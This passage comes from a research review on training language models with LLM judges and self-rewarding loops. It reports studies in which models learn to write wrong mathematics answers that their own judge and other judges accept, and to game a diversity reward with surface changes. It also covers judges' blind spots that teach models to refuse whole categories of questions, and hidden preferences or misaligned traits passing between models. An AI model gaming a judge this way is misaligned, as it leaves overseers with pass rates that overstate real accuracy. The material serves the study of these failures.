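| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think and Instruct lines, most of the loss of variety came from imitating examples, before any judge's preferences entered training. The Instruct line lost more variety during DPO than the Think line did. This is consistent with an effect of the judge, because the Instruct line added preference pairs labeled by a GPT model. But it also added multi-turn conversations, and its answers were still more varied than the Think line's when DPO began, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

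The answers became more alike in content than in wording. In the Think line, variety of meaning in short stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some loss of variety is desirable, since a model that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming test and 83% on IFEval.

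The convergence may begin even earlier. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a short round of fine-tuning that included 30 metaphors. On topics those metaphors did not cover, the model clearly favored certain comparisons, such as time as a river. Adding one example of the model's favorite comparison for each topic raised its frequency to between 48% and 92%, but a single example of an implausible comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. This resembles training on rewards, which amplifies features that the model already produces.

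Fortier and colleagues also noticed more bold type in sample answers after the final stage of training, which used rewards that a program can check. Judges often favor such formatting, but this stage did not use a judge.

Reinforcement learning can also remove variety without a judge. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a model that could solve database problems in five styles used mostly one after GRPO with the usual KL penalty. Computing the penalty in the opposite direction, which penalizes the model more for dropping answers it used to give, preserved much more of the variety.

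*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes training a model with direct rewards for variety in genre, tone and style. Because longer stories can affect the measures of variety, the researchers added a length penalty that kept stories close to their original length.

Using a judge to reward variety is risky, however. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to solve mathematics problems in more varied ways, using a Qwen judge to reward differences in approach. A GPT judge not used in training checked the results. For models that had not trained on this reward, the GPT judge found more variety than the Qwen judge did. After training, the Qwen judge found more, although the real variety of approaches had not improved. The model had learned to write solutions that looked different mainly to the judge that rewarded them.

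## What happens when models are trained on their own judgments, round after round?

In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, a model trains on its own verdicts, and the updated model then writes and judges the answers for the next round. Each DPO pair uses the answer the model scored highest as the chosen one and the answer it scored lowest as the rejected one.

A developer can also have an older model judge its successor, as when Kimi K2 checked answers to visual puzzles for Kimi K2.5. The judge stays the same while the successor trains, whereas a model trained on its own judgments changes as both writer and judge with every update.

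Repeated rounds also let the model move further from the original, because each round usually measures change against the latest model instead. In the earlier DPO example, a judge that picked the longer of two equally good answers in 60% of pairs raised the share of long answers from 20% to 27% at β = 1. If the original model remains the reference, further rounds leave the optimum at 27%. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5. The share then reaches 36% after two rounds and 65% after five, although the judge's preference never changes.

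In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast without using a judge. They gave a small Qwen3 model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and ran DPO for several cycles. The chosen answers always came from a recent version of the model and the rejected ones from the original, so the setup favored the model's own output. The trait grew in many runs, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the latest weights, but it mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the original weights. Training a fresh successor is closer to restarting.

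### More convincing wrong answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested the loop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without seeing the correct solution. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou compared the model's verdicts with the known solutions on 1,319 separate questions. On average over three runs, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20.

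On a subset of 128 questions, the original, untrained judge accepted 65% of the original model's wrong answers and 89% of the trained model's. Because the same judge scored both, leniency cannot explain the increase, and the wrong answers must have become more convincing. The trained model's accepted wrong answers were also shorter on average than the original model's, so a preference for length does not explain the increase either. When Zhou extended the loop to five rounds, the pass rate rose to about 0.9 and stayed there, so the gap opened early and did not keep widening.

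Rewarding the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. A control run used the same algorithm, DPO, and the same data, but rewarded exact agreement with the known solution. Its accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the reward, not from DPO.

With Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, three of five runs showed inflation. In those three runs, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no inflation.

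### The gap and its ceiling

Let a be the model's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate on wrong answers, and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge passes a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)·FPR of all answers. Subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)·FPR − a·FNR

Before training, the model's accuracy was 0.209, and its judgments had a false positive rate of 0.651 and a false negative rate of 0.036. This gives a gap of 0.51 between judged and actual accuracy. In one run, the false positive rate then rose to 0.906 while accuracy barely moved, which gives a gap of about 0.72. The average gap over the three runs was 0.735.

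The gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's actual accuracy, a, is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and it then equals 1 − a. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it always holds when both are measured at the same time, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. The testable claim is that training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged, which would let a developer calculate the maximum gap in advance.

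| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the first two rows by turning off the model's reasoning and requiring a short, structured answer. This left many mistakes for training to make more convincing. With reasoning on, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but there were few of them. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

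A low starting FPR also helps. Llama 3.1 8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and its gap grew less. Zhou ranks settings by risk by multiplying the starting FPR by 1 − a. Like the exposure measure for individual flaws, this product reflects how many wrong answers the judge would reward at the start.

Suppressed reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar gap appeared when a model reasoned normally about programming problems. Without any training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and selected the one it judged best. This raised the gap from 0.20 with a single program to 0.59, but the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

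### Judges from other families

Qwen3-4B learned to give wrong answers that other judges also accepted. The table shows the share of its wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run, before and after Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
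| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Over three runs, the panel's average rose from 44% to 65%. A panel helps little when its members find the same answers convincing. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If three such judges' verdicts were independent, they would unanimously accept 12.5%, but here they unanimously accept (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2, or 26%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the figure rises to 51%. In the experiment, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their verdicts were independent.

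Using the panel as the reward raised the share of the model's wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

The failure also occurs when a different model does the judging. When Zhou trained a Qwen model on a Llama judge's verdicts, the gap was still 0.40, compared with 0.61 when Qwen3-4B judged itself on questions from the same subset.

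### Making the judge answer first

The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject an answer when uncertain. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted a verdict as acceptance only if that answer matched the proposed one. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the proposed answer throughout.

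Showing the judge a proposed answer biases it toward that answer. A judge that first commits to its own answer independently can accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7%. The judge that was only told to recompute had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, so it was not working independently. The comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the proposed answer, however, because the first prompt also ended in a score and the second in an exact match.

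Hiding the proposed answer from the judge entirely worked about as well. On the full test set, the judge accepted 1.0% of the trained model's wrong answers and 97% of its correct ones. When this method supplied the reward during training, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This stopped the model from learning to deceive the judge, but its accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

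The remedy also needs a judge that can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems as a judge but only about 20% as the writer, because the experiment limited its reasoning when it wrote. That gave the judge an advantage it would not have on problems beyond the model's ability. In the programming test, committing to an answer first reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.38 to 0.23 but increased it for the weaker Qwen3-1.7B from 0.59 to 0.64. Zhou leaves essays and advice, which have no single answer to match, to future work.

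### Gains from self-rewarding

Other experiments found that self-rewarding improves models, at least for a few rounds. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, and *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports three on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The table gives both papers' AlpacaEval win rates, corrected for length.

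| Rounds completed | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | Characters per answer | Mistral-7B-Instruct, win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 1,324 | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 13.3% | 1,567 | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 17.0% | 1,789 | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 1,865 | 24.0% | 2,871 |
| 4 | 19.9% | 1,882 | – | – |

Llama's length-corrected win rate more than doubled, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. Mistral's peaked after one round, but its uncorrected win rate kept rising, from 16.1% to 28.4%, as its answers nearly doubled in length. A developer who looked only at the uncorrected figure would have thought the model was steadily improving. Zhou, Guo and colleagues also report that Mistral was a poor judge, choosing correctly on only about 60% of test pairs, when guessing would get 50%.

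The AlpacaEval verdicts come from GPT models, which may share some of the trained models' preferences. Scores on GSM8K, which has an answer key, changed much less, with Llama going from 53.0% to 55.0% and Mistral from 49.4% to 49.8%. Neither model was trained mainly on mathematics, so these results do not rule out real improvement in conversation.

Repeated rounds can also make a model's best and worst answers to the same prompt more alike. As Llama improved, the gap between the scores of these answers, as measured by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. Wang, Wang and colleagues show that similar pairs weaken the DPO update. They kept the answers different by taking weak ones from the original model and strong ones from a temporary, further-trained version. After two rounds of this, the model reached a length-corrected win rate of 27.9%, using about as much compute as four ordinary rounds. Using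 a separate judge, Auto-J 13B, instead of the model's own verdicts also improved the results.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a small Gemma model improved at logic puzzles when trained without correct answers, but training with them helped more. Three rounds of DPO without correct answers raised its accuracy from 31.0% to 44.1%. A single round with correct answers reached 46.6%, and adding such a round after the unsupervised ones brought accuracy to about 53%.

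Labels within a loop can also vary in quality between kinds of pairs. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge and a problem solver together, and labels pairs by assuming that certain answers are better. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside check, agreed with one kind of label more than 60% of the time in every round. Another kind favored answers produced by dividing the problem into parts. Claude agreed with those labels 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time in the first three.

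### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. Their reward is not a prompted verdict but the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own answer. Success means that the model puts nearly all its probability on its favorite answer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which it fails to put more than 1 − δ there after T rounds is at most

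1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of training examples per round, and κ₀ measures the starting model's uncertainty. κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer, so a model that always gives that answer a probability of 0.25 has κ₀ = 4. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially over the rounds, so the starting model's uncertainty matters less with each round. With only one round, it still matters, because the failure rate can be as high as roughly √(κ₀/n).

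The proof assumes that training can reach the best model under its objective and that the KL penalty is weak. It also assumes that in every round the favorite answer has a probability of at least c and a lead, measured by γ, over the next most likely answer. None of these assumptions requires the favorite answer to be correct.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. With this reward and β = 1, the optimum of each round squares the odds between them, so the wrong answer's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. This counts as success by the theorem's standard. Fu and colleagues describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the theorem covers only hesitation, and a confidently held bias would survive.

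Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, observed this problem in reinforcement learning. One common self-reward gives 1 to every answer that agrees with the majority of the model's samples and 0 to the rest. When the majority is right, every reward is correct. But if five of eight samples share a wrong answer, two are right and one has a different wrong answer, seven of the eight rewards are incorrect. The reward reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often, and in their runs errors accumulated and the reward drifted toward favoring wrong answers. Rewards from a judge depended less on the model's confidence overall, but could still follow it closely on wrong answers.

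### Does self-preference grow?

A model that accepts more of its own mistakes does not necessarily favor itself more, since it might also accept more of other models' mistakes. Llama's acceptance of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers rose by 9 points, compared with 20 to 26 for the Qwen judges, which could point to family favoritism. But Gemma's rose by 15 points, even though it started at 76% and had little room to increase. To show that self-preference had grown, an experiment would have to compare the model's answers with equally good answers from other models after every round.

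*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of repeated self-evaluation, found growing bias but did not train the models. It had them translate text, criticize their own translations and revise them ten times. The bias is the model's score for its own translation minus a score based on human marking, on a scale that allows differences of up to 25 points. For translations from Yoruba to English, bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. One person marked 50 examples at each stage, and their scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations.

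Xu and colleagues also imitated the selection step of self-rewarding by having a model choose the best of its own translations from a growing number of samples. For Llama 2 7B, the bias, this time measured against an automatic measure of quality, rose from 8.8 with one sample to 20.9 with 32.

Selection alone can cause such a rise. If 32 translations are equally good and the model's scores contain only random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will on average be about 2 points too high. With four translations, it will be about 1 point too high. The revision experiment also selected by score, since it kept a revision only when the model scored it higher. Overestimation can therefore grow even if the judge's preferences never change, and the study did not test how much the model would overestimate other models' text under the same selection. The overestimation still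 matters for training, because the model learns from the overrated answers.

Later experiments with repeated training mostly track accuracy, win rates or other traits. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested a single round of seven methods that train models on their own outputs, including a form of self-rewarding, on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, but the methods generally reduced exploitation of flawed tests. In the self-rewarding method, the model trained on all its answers and its own scores for them, including the low-scoring answers, so any effect came from retraining on its own text and scores, not from selecting high-scoring answers.

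### Successive versions of deployed models

Comparing released versions of a model gives only indirect evidence of whether self-judging strengthens self-preference. In the test of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, self-preference was 0.024 for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and 0.226 for the later DeepSeek-V3.2. The increase is consistent with such an effect, but much else changed between the two versions, so the test does not show what role self-judging played. Other results point the opposite way. Kimi K2 Thinking undervalued its own answers, although Kimi K2 had ranked its own answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored itself least of the four Claude models in Anthropic's test.

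Self-preference does not rise uniformly among the deployed models in these comparisons. The comparisons cannot show what self-judging contributed, because that would require versions of one model saved before and after each round and a record of the verdicts it trained on.

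## Do a judge's blind spots and hidden preferences pass into the model it trains?

Length bias is an obvious thing to test for, but other biases are harder to anticipate. A judge may have a blind spot, where it rejects most correct answers to one kind of question, or a hidden preference for text with a pattern that no human reader would notice. Both can pass into the trained model, though researchers have measured large shifts from blind spots and small ones from hidden preferences.

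### Answering or abstaining

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only if the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. The study covers 814 runs. In a typical run, the model trained on 750 questions for 120 steps of GRPO, with LoRA and a KL penalty, and then answered about 750 new questions.

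The runs differed mainly in the grader. Some used an answer key, and others used open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which were given only the question and the answer and returned the probability that the answer was right. Two graders had more knowledge to draw on: Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a Qwen judge that was given the reference answer. Another grader used the untrained model's own votes. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 of its answers to each question, and if at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

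With the usual threshold of 50%, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models it trained learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds until each judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the answers. At the 35% setting, most judges rejected answers they had rated as probably right.

Strictness alone forces a judge to reject some right answers, whereas a blind spot affects which ones it rejects. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. Llama was right on 83% of the questions from PopQA, one of three question collections, so a judge that accepted 35% of its answers had to reject at least 58% of the right ones.

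The table shows results for models trained on PopQA. The score, from 0 to 100, is the training reward recalculated with the true answers. The last two columns give the share of capitals of former states that each model knew before training but refused to name afterwards.

| Grader | Score, Qwen | Score, Llama | Capitals refused, Qwen | Capitals refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
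| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge with the reference answer | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| The model's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, usual threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 50% | 70.4 | 74.3 | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

### Verdicts on single answers

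A judge's mistake about one answer hardly affects the trained model's answers to other questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The model had memorized each rewarded mistake for the question that earned the reward.

The result was the same with a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula that no model could infer from the text. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers on training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those on new questions, the rate expected by chance.

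A grader's correct knowledge did not carry over well either. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with its untrained version, which answered every question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least, so that both abstained equally often. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below their untrained versions. Those trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 0.3 points above, and those trained with the better-informed Qwen judge scored 1.0 above, but neither gain is clearly different from zero. Models trained with these three graders corrected about one more answer per hundred questions than models trained on their own vote.

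A reward can only make some of the model's existing answers more likely, so it can't supply a fact the model never produces. The grader also isn't available when the model answers a new question. The model mainly learned to use its own uncertainty in a single answer instead of needing 32 samples.

### Twelve answers about former states

Before training, Llama named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know". It gave the same answer for the capitals of the Ottoman Empire, Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary, but still named the capitals of Kazakhstan and the United States.

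To measure the loss, Yue and Vance compiled questions about 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Llama originally knew the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day states. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it refused to name 98% of those former-state capitals and 1% of the present-day ones. Training with three other strict judges led Llama to refuse 89% to 94% of the former-state capitals. A control grader rejected answers at random, often enough that its models abstained as much overall as those trained with strict judges, but they refused only about half of the former-state capitals.

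Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" for the Roman Republic despite giving it a 96% probability of being right, because at this setting it accepted only answers above about 98%.

Yue and Vance then tested whether these few verdicts caused the refusals. They built a grader that copied a strict Mistral judge's rejections, and changed only its verdicts on the twelve right answers.

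| Right answers rejected, of twelve | New former-state capitals refused, Llama | New former-state capitals refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The effect was even clearer with a more lenient grader, which copied the Qwen judge at a threshold where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the new questions about the capitals of former states when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected all twelve. Each figure is the average of three runs. The highest refusal rate in the first set of runs was 13%, and the lowest in the second was 79%.

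A rough calculation suggests why a few rejections matter so much. Suppose the model treats all 17 former-state questions alike. If the grader accepts the twelve right answers and rejects the five others, answering gets an average reward of 12/17, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". If the grader also rejects four right answers, the average for answering falls to 8/17, or 0.47, and refusing the whole category gets more reward. This fits the jump in Llama's refusals from 31% to 85%, but does not fully explain it. With a more lenient OLMo judge, which rejected five of the twelve right answers, Llama refused only 7% of the new capitals. Yue and Vance also found that a rule based on expected reward did not explain the differences between judges.

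Training with strict judges made the models refuse to answer questions but did much less damage to their knowledge. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" and its variants during decoding, Llama gave the right answer for 95% of the former-state capitals it had refused to name, and Qwen for 90%.

When forced to answer all the new questions, models trained with the strict Qwen judge lost 1.8 points of accuracy. Models can lose more knowledge when training collapses. In four runs that trained Qwen with an answer key on another collection, NQ-open, the models ended up refusing every question. When forced to answer, they were right on 4% of questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model. The key had rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because they did not match its short reference texts, so false rejections can do harm even when they do not come from a judge.

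### How a partial bias becomes a rule

A trained model can end up with a stronger bias than its judge. At the strict setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama models trained on its verdicts refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. They came close to following a rule of refusing the first kind of question and answering the second.

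The same happened with the other strict judges. Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted. The pattern was weaker in Qwen, which refused 31% to 58% of them. In seven of eight combinations of judge and threshold, Qwen's overall refusal rate for former-state capitals was lower than its judge's rejection rate. This training therefore does not always amplify the judge's rejections, even with the same judges and questions.

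The blind spot also appeared in questions of the form "In what country is X?", where the judges had often rejected right answers. Llama models trained with strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples. The refusal rate was 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. For Qwen, the three rates were 52%, 27% and 4%.

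### Why the usual measures and a jury miss it

A model can stop giving a whole category of right answers while its overall accuracy and abstention rates look normal. Compared with random rejections, strict judges changed which right answers models withheld but barely changed how many. At the same abstention rate, models trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, and models trained with random rejections withheld 26.6.

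In the lenient experiment with the twelve answers, the model that refused 90% of former-state capitals abstained on only 6% of ordinary new questions, while the model that refused 5% of those capitals abstained on 8%. A developer watching only the abstention rate would have thought the first model slightly more willing to answer. The score from the answer key fell from 74.1 to 71.4, but the developer could not tell from that drop which category was missing.

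A threshold that looks like a good compromise can have the same problem. When the threshold was set so that the Qwen judge accepted as many of Llama's answers as the answer key did, the trained model gave about a third as many wrong answers as with the usual threshold and scored about the same. But it also refused an average of 42% of the questions about former-state capitals. Individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%, so a developer who tested only one run could easily underestimate the risk.

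Using several judges did not help at the strict setting. Yue and Vance combined five judges from different developers and accepted an answer if at least three of them did. This jury was better than its members at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected eleven of the twelve training answers in the Qwen experiment and ten in the Llama experiment. The trained models refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals. When one judge wrongly rejected an answer on PopQA, at least two of three other judges also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the judge.

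A more lenient jury rejected only two and four of the twelve, so it might have preserved the category, but the researchers did not train models with it. The result therefore shows only that a majority vote can preserve a shared blind spot.

### What carries over

Yue and Vance use a transfer ratio to distinguish memorized verdicts from general patterns. The ratio is the effect of a grader's errors on new questions divided by their effect on training questions.

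| Error in the grader | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|
| Accepts arbitrarily chosen wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Strict judge rejects right answers | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The form of an answer carries over because a model can use it on any question. Models trained with a grader that accepted long wrong answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In an extreme case without a KL penalty, a smaller model called Granite answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence because its judge accepted it.

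A judge's preference for a particular form of answer can also be useful. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered NQ-open questions in full sentences, and its answers were about twice as long as before. Among the questions it still answered, it corrected about a third of its original errors. Some of these corrections may reflect generous grading, but Yue and Vance read fourteen of the new answers and found that most corrected a year or a place.

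Training on the model's own vote largely avoided the judges' blind spot, as the first table shows. Averaged over six combinations of model and question collection, it scored within 0.2 points of training on the answer key. It failed in one combination, Qwen on TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points lower. There the model often gave the same wrong answer in most of its samples. A stricter voting rule fixed this, but finding the right rule required some labeled questions.

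The experiments give strong causal evidence that blind spots spread from judge to model on short factual questions, because the researchers changed twelve verdicts and kept almost everything else the same. Whether this happens with essays or advice is unknown. Yue and Vance tried to set up a similar test with harmless and harmful open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not concentrate in particular categories. The effect was weaker in models smaller than 7B. The danger is greatest when a judge of modest ability has to be strict. The two better-informed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the Qwen judge with the reference answer, caused no loss of capitals at their usual settings.

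### Preferences with no visible trace

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly misaligned behavior can spread the same way.

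According to Nature Asia, the mechanism behind subliminal learning remains unclear. The effect occurs mainly when both models are the same, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models, but the paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a single training method, which would make it less general.

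In those experiments, the second model learns to imitate text written by the first. A judge normally writes no text for the trained model to imitate, so a hidden preference would have to pass through the judge's choices or scores.

### Labels on lists of numbers

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choices are enough. A neutral Qwen2.5-7B wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model acted as the judge, with an instruction that it loved cats, lions or pandas. For each list y, the researchers calculated

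score = ln P(y | animal-loving judge) − ln P(y | neutral judge)

The highest-scoring list became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring list the rejected answer. The trained model either imitated the preferred lists or learned from the pairs by DPO. A comparison model was trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed. Multiple-choice questions with five animals measured each model's preference for the judge's animal, and the table gives the difference between the two models in the paper's units.

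| Judge's animal | Imitation, round 1 | Imitation, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

All the differences were toward the judge's preferences, but they were small for pandas. A second round strengthened the effect under imitation and weakened it under DPO, so the experiment does not show that repeated training generally amplifies hidden preferences.

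Magistrali and colleagues describe the label as a channel of one bit per comparison, but the judge also determined which two of the five lists formed the pair. There are 20 ways to choose a preferred and a rejected list from five, or about 4.3 bits per prompt.

The scoring formula also makes the hidden preference unusually prominent, because subtracting the neutral judge's score removes nearly everything else that affects the judge's choice. An ordinary judge compares answers without this subtraction. When the researchers instead asked an animal-loving judge to choose in words between two lists, the effect disappeared or reversed. If the preference had transferred, the model trained on the judge's choices would have preferred the judge's animal more than the reversed-label model did on over 50% of questions. It did so on 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Judges that had been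 fine-tuned to love the animal gave mixed results.

### Scores in reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score as the reward when training Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the reward for each list was the log-likelihood the judge gave to the text. The judge was usually the same base model as the one being trained, either instructed to love an animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. The rules for the lists excluded the animals' names.

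Each run had a partner with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that loved another animal. Let B be the model's average log-probability for the first animal's name minus that for the second, over 40 questions about preferences. The measure of transfer after 80 steps is

S = ½[(change in B under the first judge) − (change in B under the second judge)]

Subtracting the second run removes changes that both judges cause, such as learning the required format. Kim and Choi repeated the experiment for two models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, giving 48 settings. They excluded two settings in which the starting model broke the rules too often.

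The researchers detected transfer in 17 of the 48 settings at a 5% false-discovery rate, a threshold meant to limit the expected share of false positives among the positive results. In all 17, the model moved toward its judge's animal, but the shifts were small. At S = 0.035, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the paired runs by a factor of e^0.07, or 1.07. If the two names were equally likely in one run, the first would have 51.7% of their combined probability in the other. In the 12 settings where the researchers sampled ordinary answers, none of the changes in choice remained significant after they corrected for testing several settings.

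### The four stages

Kim and Choi explain the results with a covariance like the one Soubki and colleagues applied to single updates. For each list, let d be half the difference between the advantages it receives from the two judges, and let k be how much more probable the list becomes when the model's weights move toward preferring the first animal. The first update changes S approximately in proportion to Cov(d, k).

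Suppose the elephant judge favors the first of two lists, so d is 0.1 for the first and −0.1 for the second. If k is 2 for the first and −2 for the second, the covariance is 0.2, and rewarding the first list also moves the model toward elephants. If the k values are swapped, the same judge moves the model away from elephants. If k is 2 for both lists, the judge's preference has no effect. Transfer therefore depends on the trained model as well as the judge.

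The researchers divide the process into four stages. In the first, emission, the judge's preference affects its scores, which happened in 45 of the 46 settings they tested. With invented words, a judge tended to favor letters from its animal's name. With numbers, it favored larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal. Changing "You love" to "You hate" in the instruction left most of the number preferences in place, so the word for the animal mattered more than the attitude toward it.

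Absorption, the second stage, requires the scores to favor lists that move the model toward the animal. Kim and Choi measure it as the correlation between d and k before training. Across 48 combinations of judge and animal pair in one Llama setup, this measure had a correlation of 0.65 with the final transfer.

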